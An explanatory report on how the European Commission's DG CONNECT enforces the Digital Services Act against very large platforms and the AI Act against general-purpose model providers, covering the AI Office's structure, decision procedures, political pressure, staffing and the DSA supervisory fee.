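# Digital Services Act enforcement and the EU AI Office inside DG CONNECT

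## The two laws and what the Commission enforces under each

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union. Its staff work in departments called directorates-general, each covering a policy field like a national ministry. A director-general, who is a senior civil servant, runs each department under the political leadership of a Commissioner. The department for digital matters is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, or DG CONNECT (also written DG CNECT in official papers).

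One group of enforcers in DG CONNECT supervises the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. The other, the AI Office, supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

The platform enforcers had a head start of about three years over the AI Office. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), an annual account of what DSA enforcement costs, counts 19 formal proceedings against very large services between 2023 and the end of 2025. By July 2026 the Commission had also fined three companies, X, Temu and AliExpress. The AI Office could not compel a model provider to do anything until 2 August 2026. Did the experience with platforms shape how the Commission enforces the duties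 on AI models, or did the AI Office find its methods elsewhere or have to invent them?

### A body that proposes laws and also enforces some of them

The Commission is best known for proposing legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt. Both the DSA and the AI Act were adopted this way. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and national authorities normally enforce it. If a state fails to enforce a regulation, the Commission can take that state to court, but it usually does not deal with individual companies.

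In competition law, Commission officials have for decades investigated cartels and abuses of market power themselves, demanded documents from firms and fined them. The DSA extended this arrangement to online platforms, and in its published questions and answers on the law the Commission described its new powers as similar to those it has in antitrust proceedings. The AI Act extended it to AI models. According to Recital 162, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the reason is that central enforcement makes the best use of expertise the EU has already gathered in one place.

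### The Digital Services Act: the largest services, and everyone else

The DSA applies to online intermediaries, meaning businesses that carry, store or spread information for other people. A few of its duties apply to every intermediary, more apply to hosting services, and still more apply to online platforms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines an online platform as a hosting service that, at its users' request, stores what they provide and disseminates it to the public. Social networks and online marketplaces are the standard examples. The comments section of an online newspaper usually falls outside the definition because it is a minor feature of another service.

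The top layer covers very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The Commission designates these services by decision, and the threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The blog EU Law Analysis (2026) gives the same threshold as 10% of the EU population.

The Commission mostly relies on user numbers declared by the companies, though for a few services it has determined for itself whether they meet the threshold of 45 million users. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that all three decisions rest on figures the providers had declared. Roblox had declared 46.6 million, slightly above the threshold. A newly designated service has four months to comply, so these three have until the end of December 2026. The Commission can also withdraw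 a designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, a pornography site that had dropped below 45 million users. The extra duties lapsed four months later.

The European Commission designates individual services, so one company can have several, as Google does with five. The Commission's list of 6 November 2026 contains 28 services, up from 24 at the end of 2025. Of the 28, 25 are platforms and three are search engines (Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT).

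Who enforces what depends on the size of the service and then on the duty. The rule is in Article 56 of the DSA, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*:

- The Commission alone enforces Section 5 of Chapter III, the part of the law that binds only very large services. Its central duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale risks to society that a service may create. It also covers independent audits and access to data for researchers.
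- The Commission and national regulators both have powers over very large services for the rest of the DSA, such as the rules on handling reports of illegal content.
- National regulators alone enforce the law against all other intermediaries. The member state in which the company has its main EU establishment is the one responsible, and each state has a Digital Services Coordinator to lead the work.

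Where the Commission and national coordinators share enforcement powers, a national coordinator can act against a very large service only if the Commission has not opened its own proceedings, as *Digital Services Act Decoded #1* explains.

The cases that the Commission opened against four pornography platforms in May 2025 involve both layers of duties. The Commission suspected the platforms of failing to give minors a high level of protection, which is a duty for any online platform that minors can use. It also suspected them of failing to assess and reduce the risks that their services create for minors, which is a duty only for very large services. If the Commission had not opened these cases, a national coordinator could have pursued the first suspected breach but not the second.

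Under purely national enforcement, Ireland's coordinator would have supervised most of the services that matter to the whole EU. It is the competent coordinator for 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list, including YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X. The Netherlands has six, and four other countries share the remaining five.

### The AI Act: systems and models

The AI Act regulates AI systems and AI models. An AI system is something that people use for a purpose, such as a program that sorts job applications. The Act grades systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. A model is the trained component inside a system, and one model can be part of thousands of systems.

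The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Because the definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises it as counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and it can generate language. The Act itself presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold.

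*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
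- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk. The first duty requires providers to hand over documentation only "on request", so enforcers do not have it until an authority asks for it.

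For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. Providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model.

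Words like "adequate" and "state of the art" leave a company's engineers guessing about much of what is required. Independent experts drew up the Code of Practice in 2025 to make the requirements clearer. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

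Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties under the Act, but signing the Code has a modest but useful legal effect. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until it is replaced by a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, such a standard would give providers that comply with it a legal presumption that they meet the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

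Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the model duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act legally means the Commission.

National authorities, by contrast, still supervise most AI systems. The exceptions have grown since the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now also enforces the transparency rules and the bans for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The European Data Protection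 Supervisor covers the systems that EU institutions use.

The Commission supervises companies under the DSA because of the size of their audience, and under the AI Act because of what they make. A discussion forum with a few thousand members has a national regulator and would have to grow enormously before the Commission took over. A start-up with one general-purpose model and a few thousand customers comes under the AI Office from the day it puts the model on the EU market, and no national authority can step in if the Office does nothing. The AI Office therefore supervises some very small companies, which the platform enforcers do not, although the heavier duties of Article 55 apply to far fewer providers.

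### When the duties and the powers began

- **April to August 2023.** The Commission designates the first very large services on 25 April 2023. Their special duties under the DSA apply from late August.
- **24 January 2024.** The Commission creates the AI Office by its own decision, some months before the AI Act becomes law.
- **17 February 2024.** The DSA begins to apply to all other intermediaries.
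- **1 August 2024.** The AI Act enters into force, with most of its provisions still to take effect.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin to apply.

The last two dates are a year apart by design. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies the chapter on models and most of the penalties from August 2025, but delays the article on fines for model providers by another year. During that year the companies had legal duties, but the AI Office could not compel them to comply. It received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues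 as still the Office's preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough. The platform enforcers had no comparable year of dialogue, and sent X a formal request for information on 12 October 2023, less than two months after the first duties took effect.

### The matching powers

The two sets of powers look alike on paper, but that doesn't settle the question about platform experience. The DSA's powers resemble those of competition law, so both laws could have taken their shared tools from competition law. The AI Act also takes a good deal from product safety law, including harmonised standards, the presumption of conformity, and the Commission's power under Article 93 to have a model withdrawn or recalled.

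The AI Act's section on enforcement against model providers (the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists its headings in *Section 5*) has no article on inspections or on interim measures, the urgent orders an authority can make before it has finished a case. The Commission later added interim measures in its own procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

| Power | DSA, very large services | AI Act, general-purpose models |
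|---|---|---|
| Request information | Article 67 | Article 91 |
| Gain access to algorithms or models | Article 72 | Article 92 |
| Inspect premises | Article 69 | No article |
| Order interim measures | Article 70 | Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 |
| Make commitments binding | Article 71 | Article 93(3) |
| Impose fines | Article 74 | Article 101 |

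## Where the two sets of enforcers sit in DG CONNECT, and who decides

Both laws give these powers to the Commission as a whole. The Commission largely decides for itself which officials use them, and it can reorganise its staff without a vote in Parliament or the Council. In 2026 the platform enforcers and the AI Office work in separate directorates, the large divisions of a department, and the lowest-ranking official in charge of both is the director-general.

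### The organisation in 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, has had political responsibility for both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act since December 2024. Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT since 2015, works under her. EU Whoiswho's official directory entry, *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, still lists him in the post.

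The AI Office is Directorate A, directed by Lucilla Sioli. DSA enforcement is split between two other directorates. Directorate D, "Online Platforms: Economy", headed by Rita Wezenbeek, handles the economic side of the DSA and works on the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of the largest digital companies. Directorate F, "Online Platforms: Society", handles the DSA's societal side, including the protection of minors.

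Prabhat Agarwal was acting head of Directorate F at the start of 2026. The Commission announced his appointment as a director on 18 February, as Denuit reported in *Three new directors appointed within EU institution*. He rose through the DSA work. Until then he had led the unit for the protection of minors and other societal risks, and an older entry in the staff directory EUmatrix lists him in the department's digital services unit.

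Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general under Viola, oversees an area that includes both platform directorates but not the AI Office, according to EU Whoiswho's *Deputy Director-General in charge of Directorates B, D, F, G & I*.

| Level | DSA, very large services | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Henna Virkkunen | Henna Virkkunen |
| Adviser in the commissioner's cabinet | Werner Stengg | Werner Stengg |
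| Director-general | Roberto Viola | Roberto Viola |
| Deputy director-general | Renate Nikolay | Outside Nikolay's area |
| Directorate | D (Rita Wezenbeek) and F (Prabhat Agarwal) | A, the AI Office (Lucilla Sioli) |

The AI Office has six units and two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the units as:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
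- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

Judging by their names, only Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety exist mainly to supervise companies. The other four mostly support research and help businesses and public bodies use AI. The split in staff also suggests this. About 40 of the Office's 140 people work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

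Every commissioner also has a cabinet, a small private office of political advisers who read what the department sends up. In the department, one director runs both the promotion of AI and the supervision of models, while other directors enforce the DSA. Virkkunen's cabinet instead groups enforcement under the two laws together and separates it from AI innovation. According to the European Commission's list of the cabinet's members, Werner Stengg covers the DSA, the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act, and "AI safety and enforcement", while Silvia Bartolini covers AI innovation, along with excellence in AI and robotics.

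### How an AI policy directorate became the AI Office

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Less than seven weeks later, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, signed the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. According to its preamble, the Commission acted quickly because preparations for the Act needed to start as soon as possible.

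Article 1 makes the Office part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure. The Office works under the department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. Article 8, on staff and money, provides for no new posts. The officials were to come from DG CONNECT's existing AI staff or from elsewhere in the department. The Office's operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for developing and spreading digital technology.

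The Commission formed the AI Office by restructuring its former Directorate A, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Sioli, who had been director for AI and digital industry, stayed on as head of the new Office, as Kroet reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. The new structure took effect on 16 June 2024 with five units. The only unit the Office has added since then covers health and life science and is part of its work promoting AI.

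The first head of the regulatory unit was Kilian Gross, who had previously been in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy at DG CONNECT, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). He now had to prepare the enforcement of policy he had helped to make. By the start of 2026 he was running Directorate C, which promotes chips, supercomputers and quantum technology.

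For the AI Office, the Commission chose the directorate that had written the AI policy and funded AI research, rather than adding a model team to the directorate that was already investigating X and TikTok. The Office's first managers therefore knew about AI and the new law, but any experience of running cases against large companies had to come from colleagues or new recruits.

Article 3 of the Decision requires the Office to ensure that supervision under the AI Act is "fully coordinated" with the DSA and the Digital Markets Act wherever an AI system also falls under those laws. Article 5 directs it to work with other departments on testing models, and names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), the technical group that supports DSA enforcement. Neither article sets up a joint team or a procedure for sharing a case, so how closely the two sides coordinate depends on the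 managers.

### What changed in July 2025

Until mid-2025 a single directorate, Platforms Policy and Enforcement, handled the DSA. On 1 July 2025 DG CONNECT split it in two, one for societal matters and one for economic matters. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*, reported that the aim was to expand platform enforcement and strengthen the AI and cybersecurity teams. The plan also included a new senior cybersecurity post, which went to Despina Spanou. CBN's *Commission appoints Cypriot and Greek national Despina Spanou* describes her as the deputy director-general in charge of cybersecurity.

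The split follows the kinds of harm the DSA covers. Cases about addictive design or harm to minors suit Directorate F, and cases about unsafe goods on marketplaces suit Directorate D. Some companies will have cases of both kinds, and the two directorates still work in many ways like one body. In January 2026 they jointly advertised a post in a notice that describes them as sharing a field of work (European Commission, 2026). A few months earlier, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the DSA Enforcement Team* (2025) had invited applications to a single team, with places in Directorate D, Directorate F and the algorithmic transparency unit of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

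That call did not offer places in the AI Office, which has its own application form. Joint recruitment would have been an easy first step if the department had wanted a single corps of digital enforcers who could move between platforms and models. People can still change jobs inside DG CONNECT, but the 2025 reorganisation added managers on the platform side and left the AI Office where it was.

### From the case team to the College

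When officials suspect a social network of breaking the DSA, a case team in Directorate D or F collects the evidence and drafts the documents for the next step, from a request for information to a decision imposing a fine. The AI Office does the same work for model providers. Under the January 2024 Decision, the Office investigates possible infringements and evaluates models, but its task in decisions is "assisting in the preparation" of them.

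A draft then goes up through the director to the director-general. Even ordinary letters can take this route. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter to the member states' deputy ambassadors in Brussels, bears the reference of the AI Office's unit A2 but was sent in the director-general's name.

Other departments comment on a draft decision before it reaches the commissioners. This interservice consultation is part of every important Commission act. The Commission's rules of procedure require the department responsible for a draft with legal effects to consult the Legal Service, whose lawyers will have to defend the decision if the company goes to court. The Legal Service divides its lawyers into teams by policy field. EU Whoiswho's *Commissione europea* (2025), the directory of November 2025, lists a single team for the information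 society, transport, company law, intellectual property and other fields. The same few lawyers may therefore see drafts under both the DSA and the AI Act. The Secretariat-General, which serves the Commission President and coordinates the departments, has its own directorate for democracy, security and technological innovation.

The College, the 27 commissioners acting together, makes the final decision. It can vote at a meeting, where a majority of members is enough, but it settles most business by written procedure. A draft circulates with a deadline and is adopted if no commissioner objects or asks for more time. Any commissioner, even one with no responsibility for digital matters, can hold up a case by asking to discuss it at a meeting, which stops the written procedure.

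The College can let one commissioner take some steps on its behalf, and the EU's Court of Justice has set the limits in competition cases. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), it accepted that a single commissioner could order an inspection, because an inspection is a management measure that prepares a case. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), about a cartel of plastics producers, it held that the College could not delegate a decision finding an infringement, because all commissioners share responsibility for what the Commission decides. This principle, called collegiality, applies to the whole Commission, so the same limits should apply under the DSA and the AI Act. Virkkunen could then sign a demand for documents if the College had authorised her to, but she could not fine a model provider alone, and Sioli could not fine one at all.

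Competition cases also have a hearing officer, an official outside the investigating team who settles disputes about a company's procedural rights. The November 2025 directory lists one hearing officer under Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, and another under Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade, but none under Virkkunen. Unlike a company in a competition case, a platform under DSA investigation has to take complaints about access to the file to the department that is investigating it.

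### What follows from having no legal personality

The AI Office has no legal personality, so unlike EU agencies such as the European Medicines Agency, it cannot own property, sign contracts, or sue or be sued in its own name. According to a footnote to the January 2024 Decision, it is also not a "European Office" under the EU's Financial Regulation. That term covers bodies such as the EU's Publications Office, which serve several institutions and are administratively more distinct than an ordinary directorate.

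A model provider that wants to overturn a fine under the AI Act sues the Commission, as X would to overturn a fine under the DSA. It cannot argue that the AI Office and the Commission disagreed, because the Commission is legally the only decision-maker. Requests for access to documents and complaints of maladministration also go to the Commission.

Because the Office has no legal personality, it has little protection within the Commission. It has no management board, and the Commission can move its budget. Its director is a civil servant with no fixed term, whom the Commission can transfer to another post. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Office the job of enforcing the duties on AI models, but leaves the Commission free to organise its own departments. The Commission could merge the Office's safety unit with a platform directorate, or move the promotional units elsewhere, by an internal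 decision.

None of this places the AI Office below the platform enforcers, because Directorates D and F have no legal personality either. They differ mostly in appearance, since the AI Office's name and its place in the AI Act suggest a separate regulator, and Directorate F is not usually mistaken for one.

Both laws require more independence of national regulators than of the Commission. Article 50 of the DSA requires Digital Services Coordinators to act with complete independence and to take no instructions from any other public authority. The AI Act requires national market surveillance authorities to use their powers independently and without bias. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but nothing forbids a director in DG CONNECT from taking instructions from a commissioner, as an official in a ministry does from a minister.

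### The case for one department

The easiest advantage to document is speed. The AI Office had a head and a structure in June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. New agencies take far longer. The Commission proposed an EU anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, but it began work only in mid-2025 and will not supervise banks directly until 2028. On that timetable, an AI agency proposed after the political agreement of December 2023 would have missed August 2025, when the duties for AI models began, and probably the start of the enforcement powers a year later.

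The second advantage is shared knowledge, which has become more plausible as the products have converged. Agarwal named generative AI as a key issue for DSA enforcement in 2026, according to Brandstätter's *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says* (2026). Since ChatGPT's designation, OpenAI has dealt with DG CONNECT under both the DSA and the AI Act. Two separate agencies would each see only part of the company and would need a legal basis to exchange confidential documents. Cybersecurity is another example. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and that agency also supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit, Agence Europe reported. The AI Office can ask colleagues in the same building what they have learned.

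But sharing a department makes such exchange possible without guaranteeing it. The platform directorates and the AI Office have different directors, recruit separately and report through different senior managers. The January 2024 Decision would still require them to coordinate if they were in separate Commission departments. Stengg may well be the person best placed to form a single view of a company like OpenAI, but is a political adviser and runs no investigations.

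### Promoting AI and policing it

The European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* states that DG CONNECT works to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies, and lists making Europe a leading continent in AI innovation among its aims. Critics of combining these roles worry that officials will be lenient with a company whose success they also want. A European model provider such as Mistral AI is the obvious test, because the department hopes Europe will have strong AI companies of its own but must also be ready to fine them.

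The worry applies much more to the AI Office than to the platform directorates. Directorates D and F exist mainly to enforce, and other parts of the department promote technology. In the AI Office, the same director is responsible for both. Article 2 of the January 2024 Decision tasks the Office with enforcing the Act, supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and contributing to the EU's competitiveness. According to *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from the Innovative Health Initiative, Sioli is responsible for implementing the AI Act, the AI Continent Action Plan, the Apply AI strategy and the coordination of AI research. She also sits on the governing board of the Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the health industry.

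There is a reasonable case for having one office both promote and supervise AI. People who fund AI research know what current models can do, and a regulator without such people would have to rely on what the companies say. Promotion and supervision don't always conflict, since businesses may be slower to adopt a technology they don't trust. And the safety and compliance units are at least separate from the units that promote AI, so the officials who evaluate a model need not be the ones who run a programme for start-ups.

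There is very little evidence so far on whether the mixed mandate has ever changed the outcome of a case, because the AI Office's powers are only a few months old. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) is related but weak evidence. It concerns a complaint from four civil society organisations about an alleged conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a Special Envoy for Industrial AI. That complaint is about the Commission's closeness to industry in promoting AI, and it involves no investigation of a model provider. The mixed mandate is therefore a fairly clear structural risk, but nobody has yet shown that it has done damage.

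### Political and trade pressure

There is more of a record for platforms. The best-known case of a commissioner interfering in public involves Breton, who signed the decision creating the AI Office. On 12 August 2024, a few hours before Elon Musk was due to interview Donald Trump live on X, Breton posted a letter to Musk, the platform's owner. It reminded him of X's duties under the DSA and mentioned the proceedings already under way. The Commission said the next day that Breton had not agreed the timing or the wording with the President or the other commissioners. The letter did not affect the legal case, but it gave X and its supporters a reason to call the case political.

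In 2025 the pressure came from outside the Commission, which had sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. A year later, during tariff negotiations with the United States, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had put off concluding the case until the talks became clearer. The Commission maintained that its enforcement was separate from the talks. It fined X in December 2025, and later that month the United States government barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

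A competition case from the same year shows more precisely how trade concerns can affect an investigation. In early September 2025, news agencies reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google over its advertising technology because Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had objected. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Another department had prepared the case under another commissioner, but Šefčovič's objection worked because he had a say in the College's decision.

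Moving the AI Office to another department would not protect it from pressure over platform cases, because the College would still decide. This weakens one version of the argument against the present arrangement, that such pressure could spill over to model cases because Virkkunen is responsible for both. Spillover is possible, since a commissioner who is trying to calm a dispute over X has a motive to avoid a second one over a model made by xAI, which has the same owner. American officials have also lobbied on AI directly. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice while independent experts were still drafting it. The Code came out in July, about two months late. The Commission attributed the delay to requests for more time, and the letter alone doesn't prove otherwise.

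Pressure appears to have delayed the fines in the Google and X cases, but it did not prevent them. If an AI company releases a new model every few months, though, a fine that arrives half a year late may concern a model that hardly anyone still uses.

### Proposals for an independent body

Taking final decisions away from the College would require a different kind of institution, an idea the European Parliament has raised for both laws. In October 2020, Parliament asked the Commission to consider a European agency or body among the options for overseeing platforms. The Commission's DSA proposal two months later included no agency and kept the strongest powers over very large platforms for the Commission itself.

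Parliament went further on AI in June 2023, when its negotiating position on the AI Act proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. That office would have been much weaker than the present one, because it would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities. The final Act kept the Office inside the Commission and gave the Commission the power to fine model providers.

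EU law makes it hard to give an independent body strong powers. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU institutions can delegate to separate bodies. An agency may apply precise criteria, subject to review by the courts, but it may not make broad policy choices. Deciding whether a company has adequately reduced a "systemic risk" takes a lot of judgement, and a company fined by an agency would surely argue that the agency can't lawfully be given that much discretion.

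The obstacle is not absolute. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, supervises and fines credit rating agencies, and in 2014 the Court upheld its power to restrict short selling in an emergency. A law that set out model providers' duties in enough detail could probably give an agency similar powers, but the AI Act currently leaves much of that detail to the Code of Practice and standards.

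A smaller reform would keep the Office in the Commission but protect its investigations by law. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, already has this protection. It is part of the Commission, but an EU regulation forbids its director-general to take instructions on an investigation from any government or institution, including the Commission. However, OLAF can only recommend what should happen next. If the AI Office had the same status, a commissioner could not tell it to drop an inquiry, but the College of Commissioners could still decline to act on its findings.

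## Staff, money and technical experts

The largest platforms pay for their own supervision under the DSA through a yearly fee, while the AI Office depends on the EU budget. This affects how fast each team can grow. The DSA enforcement staff are also easier to count, because the DSA requires the Commission to publish an annual account of what the fee paid for.

### How many people do each job

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted about 85 people in the AI Office at the end of 2024, only around 30 of them assigned to implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and in mid-2026 Virkkunen told Parliament it had more than 140. These totals cover the whole Office, including the people who fund research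 or promote AI in health care.

The two supervisory units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, had 71 people in total in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Figures for the safety unit alone differ slightly. Virkkunen's reply, reported by Agence Europe, put it at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. A few weeks later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the same unit. Departures or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain the gap.

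The European Commission reported about 81 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for 2024 on DSA work that the fee pays for, and about 138 for 2025. The 2025 total was made up of 92 contract agents, 34 officials and temporary agents, and 12 experts on loan from national governments. Two people who each spend half the year on DSA supervision count as one FTE. The number of individuals is higher than the FTE total, because the count leaves out time spent on other DSA tasks and a person hired in October adds only a quarter of a year. Not all of them work in the platform directorates, and 26 of the 80 people recruited in 2025 joined the Commission's offices in the member states.

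| Date | Who | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Whole AI Office | About 85 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Whole AI Office | More than 125 | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | Whole AI Office | More than 140 | Agence Europe |
| Mid-2026 | AI Safety unit | More than 40 | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | Unit that evaluates models | 36 | Stan |
| August 2026 | Compliance and safety units | 71 | Politis |
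| 2024, average | Fee-funded DSA work | About 81 FTEs | European Commission |
| 2025, average | Fee-funded DSA work | About 138 FTEs | European Commission |

Lawfare argued in May 2026 that the DSA team had a larger staff than the AI Office, as well as experience from competition cases. The DSA team is now nearly twice as large, but the two appear much closer in size when compared at the same stage. The DSA team had 81 FTEs in 2024, the first full calendar year in which very large services had duties under the DSA, and the AI Office began its first year of enforcement with 71 people. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but the DSA team's main advantage may be that its staff then grew by 70% in a single year.

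### The fee that platforms pay

Article 43 of the DSA requires the Commission to recover the full estimated cost of supervising very large services from the companies that run them. The calculation, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), goes as follows:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year. It deducts any surplus left from an earlier year, or adds any deficit.
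2. It divides the total by the number of designated services, allowing for services that were designated for only part of the year.
3. It adjusts each service's amount in proportion to its average monthly users in the EU.
4. It caps what each provider pays, for all its services together, at 0.05% of worldwide net income in the previous financial year. For a company that belongs to a group, the group's profit counts.
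5. It spreads whatever the capped providers do not pay over the others, and repeats this until nothing is left.

Suppose supervision costs €30 million and three companies each run one service, with 50, 100 and 150 million users. Their shares start at €5 million, €10 million and €15 million. If the owner of the largest service made a profit of €20 billion, its cap is €10 million. The other two then divide the remaining €5 million in proportion to their users, which raises their fees to about €6.7 million and €13.3 million, if their own caps allow it.

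A company that makes no profit pays no supervisory fee. If OpenAI has no net income in the relevant year, the profitable platforms will pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

The Commission levied €58.2 million in supervisory fees in 2024 to cover its costs in 2025, and €54.8 million in 2025 to cover 2026. Every provider has paid, but several are suing. In March 2026 the Commission listed eleven pending court cases over the fee. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat object to the use of group-wide profits and to the way the Commission counts users, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

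Meta and TikTok won a challenge to their 2023 fees in September 2025, when the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court held that the Commission should have set its method of counting users in a delegated act, a type of general rule that Parliament or the Council can block, rather than in the decisions themselves. The judges did not object to the fee itself, and they left the decisions in effect for the time being. Both cases are under appeal.

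### The AI Office's money

The AI Act has no supervisory fee. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, a company that asks the Commission to assess a high-risk AI system before it goes on sale would pay for the testing, but providers of general-purpose models would still pay nothing towards their own supervision. Fines don't fund supervision either, because they go into the general EU budget.

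In its plans for the Omnibus, the Commission estimated that the Office's new duties over AI systems would need 53 FTEs. It intended to add 38 and find the other 15 among the Office's existing staff, although it described those people as already fully occupied with the AI Act. The Office depends on the Digital Europe Programme, and for 2027 the Commission planned to fund part of this enforcement work by taking about €6.3 million from the programme's budget line for promoting AI.

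### When the work grows

A newly designated platform brings the DSA enforcers more work and usually another company to pay for it. If the Commission expects more investigations, it can raise its cost estimate, and the providers have to cover the whole amount. A new model provider brings the AI Office more work but no more money. The Office then has to win a larger share of the budget, which Parliament and the Council negotiate every year, or move people from other tasks.

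The fee is set in advance, however. The Commission published its cost estimate for 2026 in June 2025, so when it opened proceedings in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot built into X, it had to work with the sum already fixed. The fee also covers only the supervisory tasks listed in Article 43. The ordinary budget paid for general policy guidance and similar DSA work, which cost another €3.6 million in 2025.

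The Commission expected to spend €29.2 million of fee income on DSA staff in 2025 but spent €21.2 million, because new staff arrived later than planned. The same thing happened in 2024, when it spent about a third less on staff than forecast. The 2025 delays, together with lower spending on other items, left a surplus of €15.7 million for the year.

The Commission may spend fee income only on DSA supervision, and it has to deduct that surplus from its cost estimate for 2027. The money could otherwise have paid for many AI specialists. The Commission put the average cost of a contract agent in 2025 at about €127,000 a year, including overheads, so 40 would cost around €5 million.

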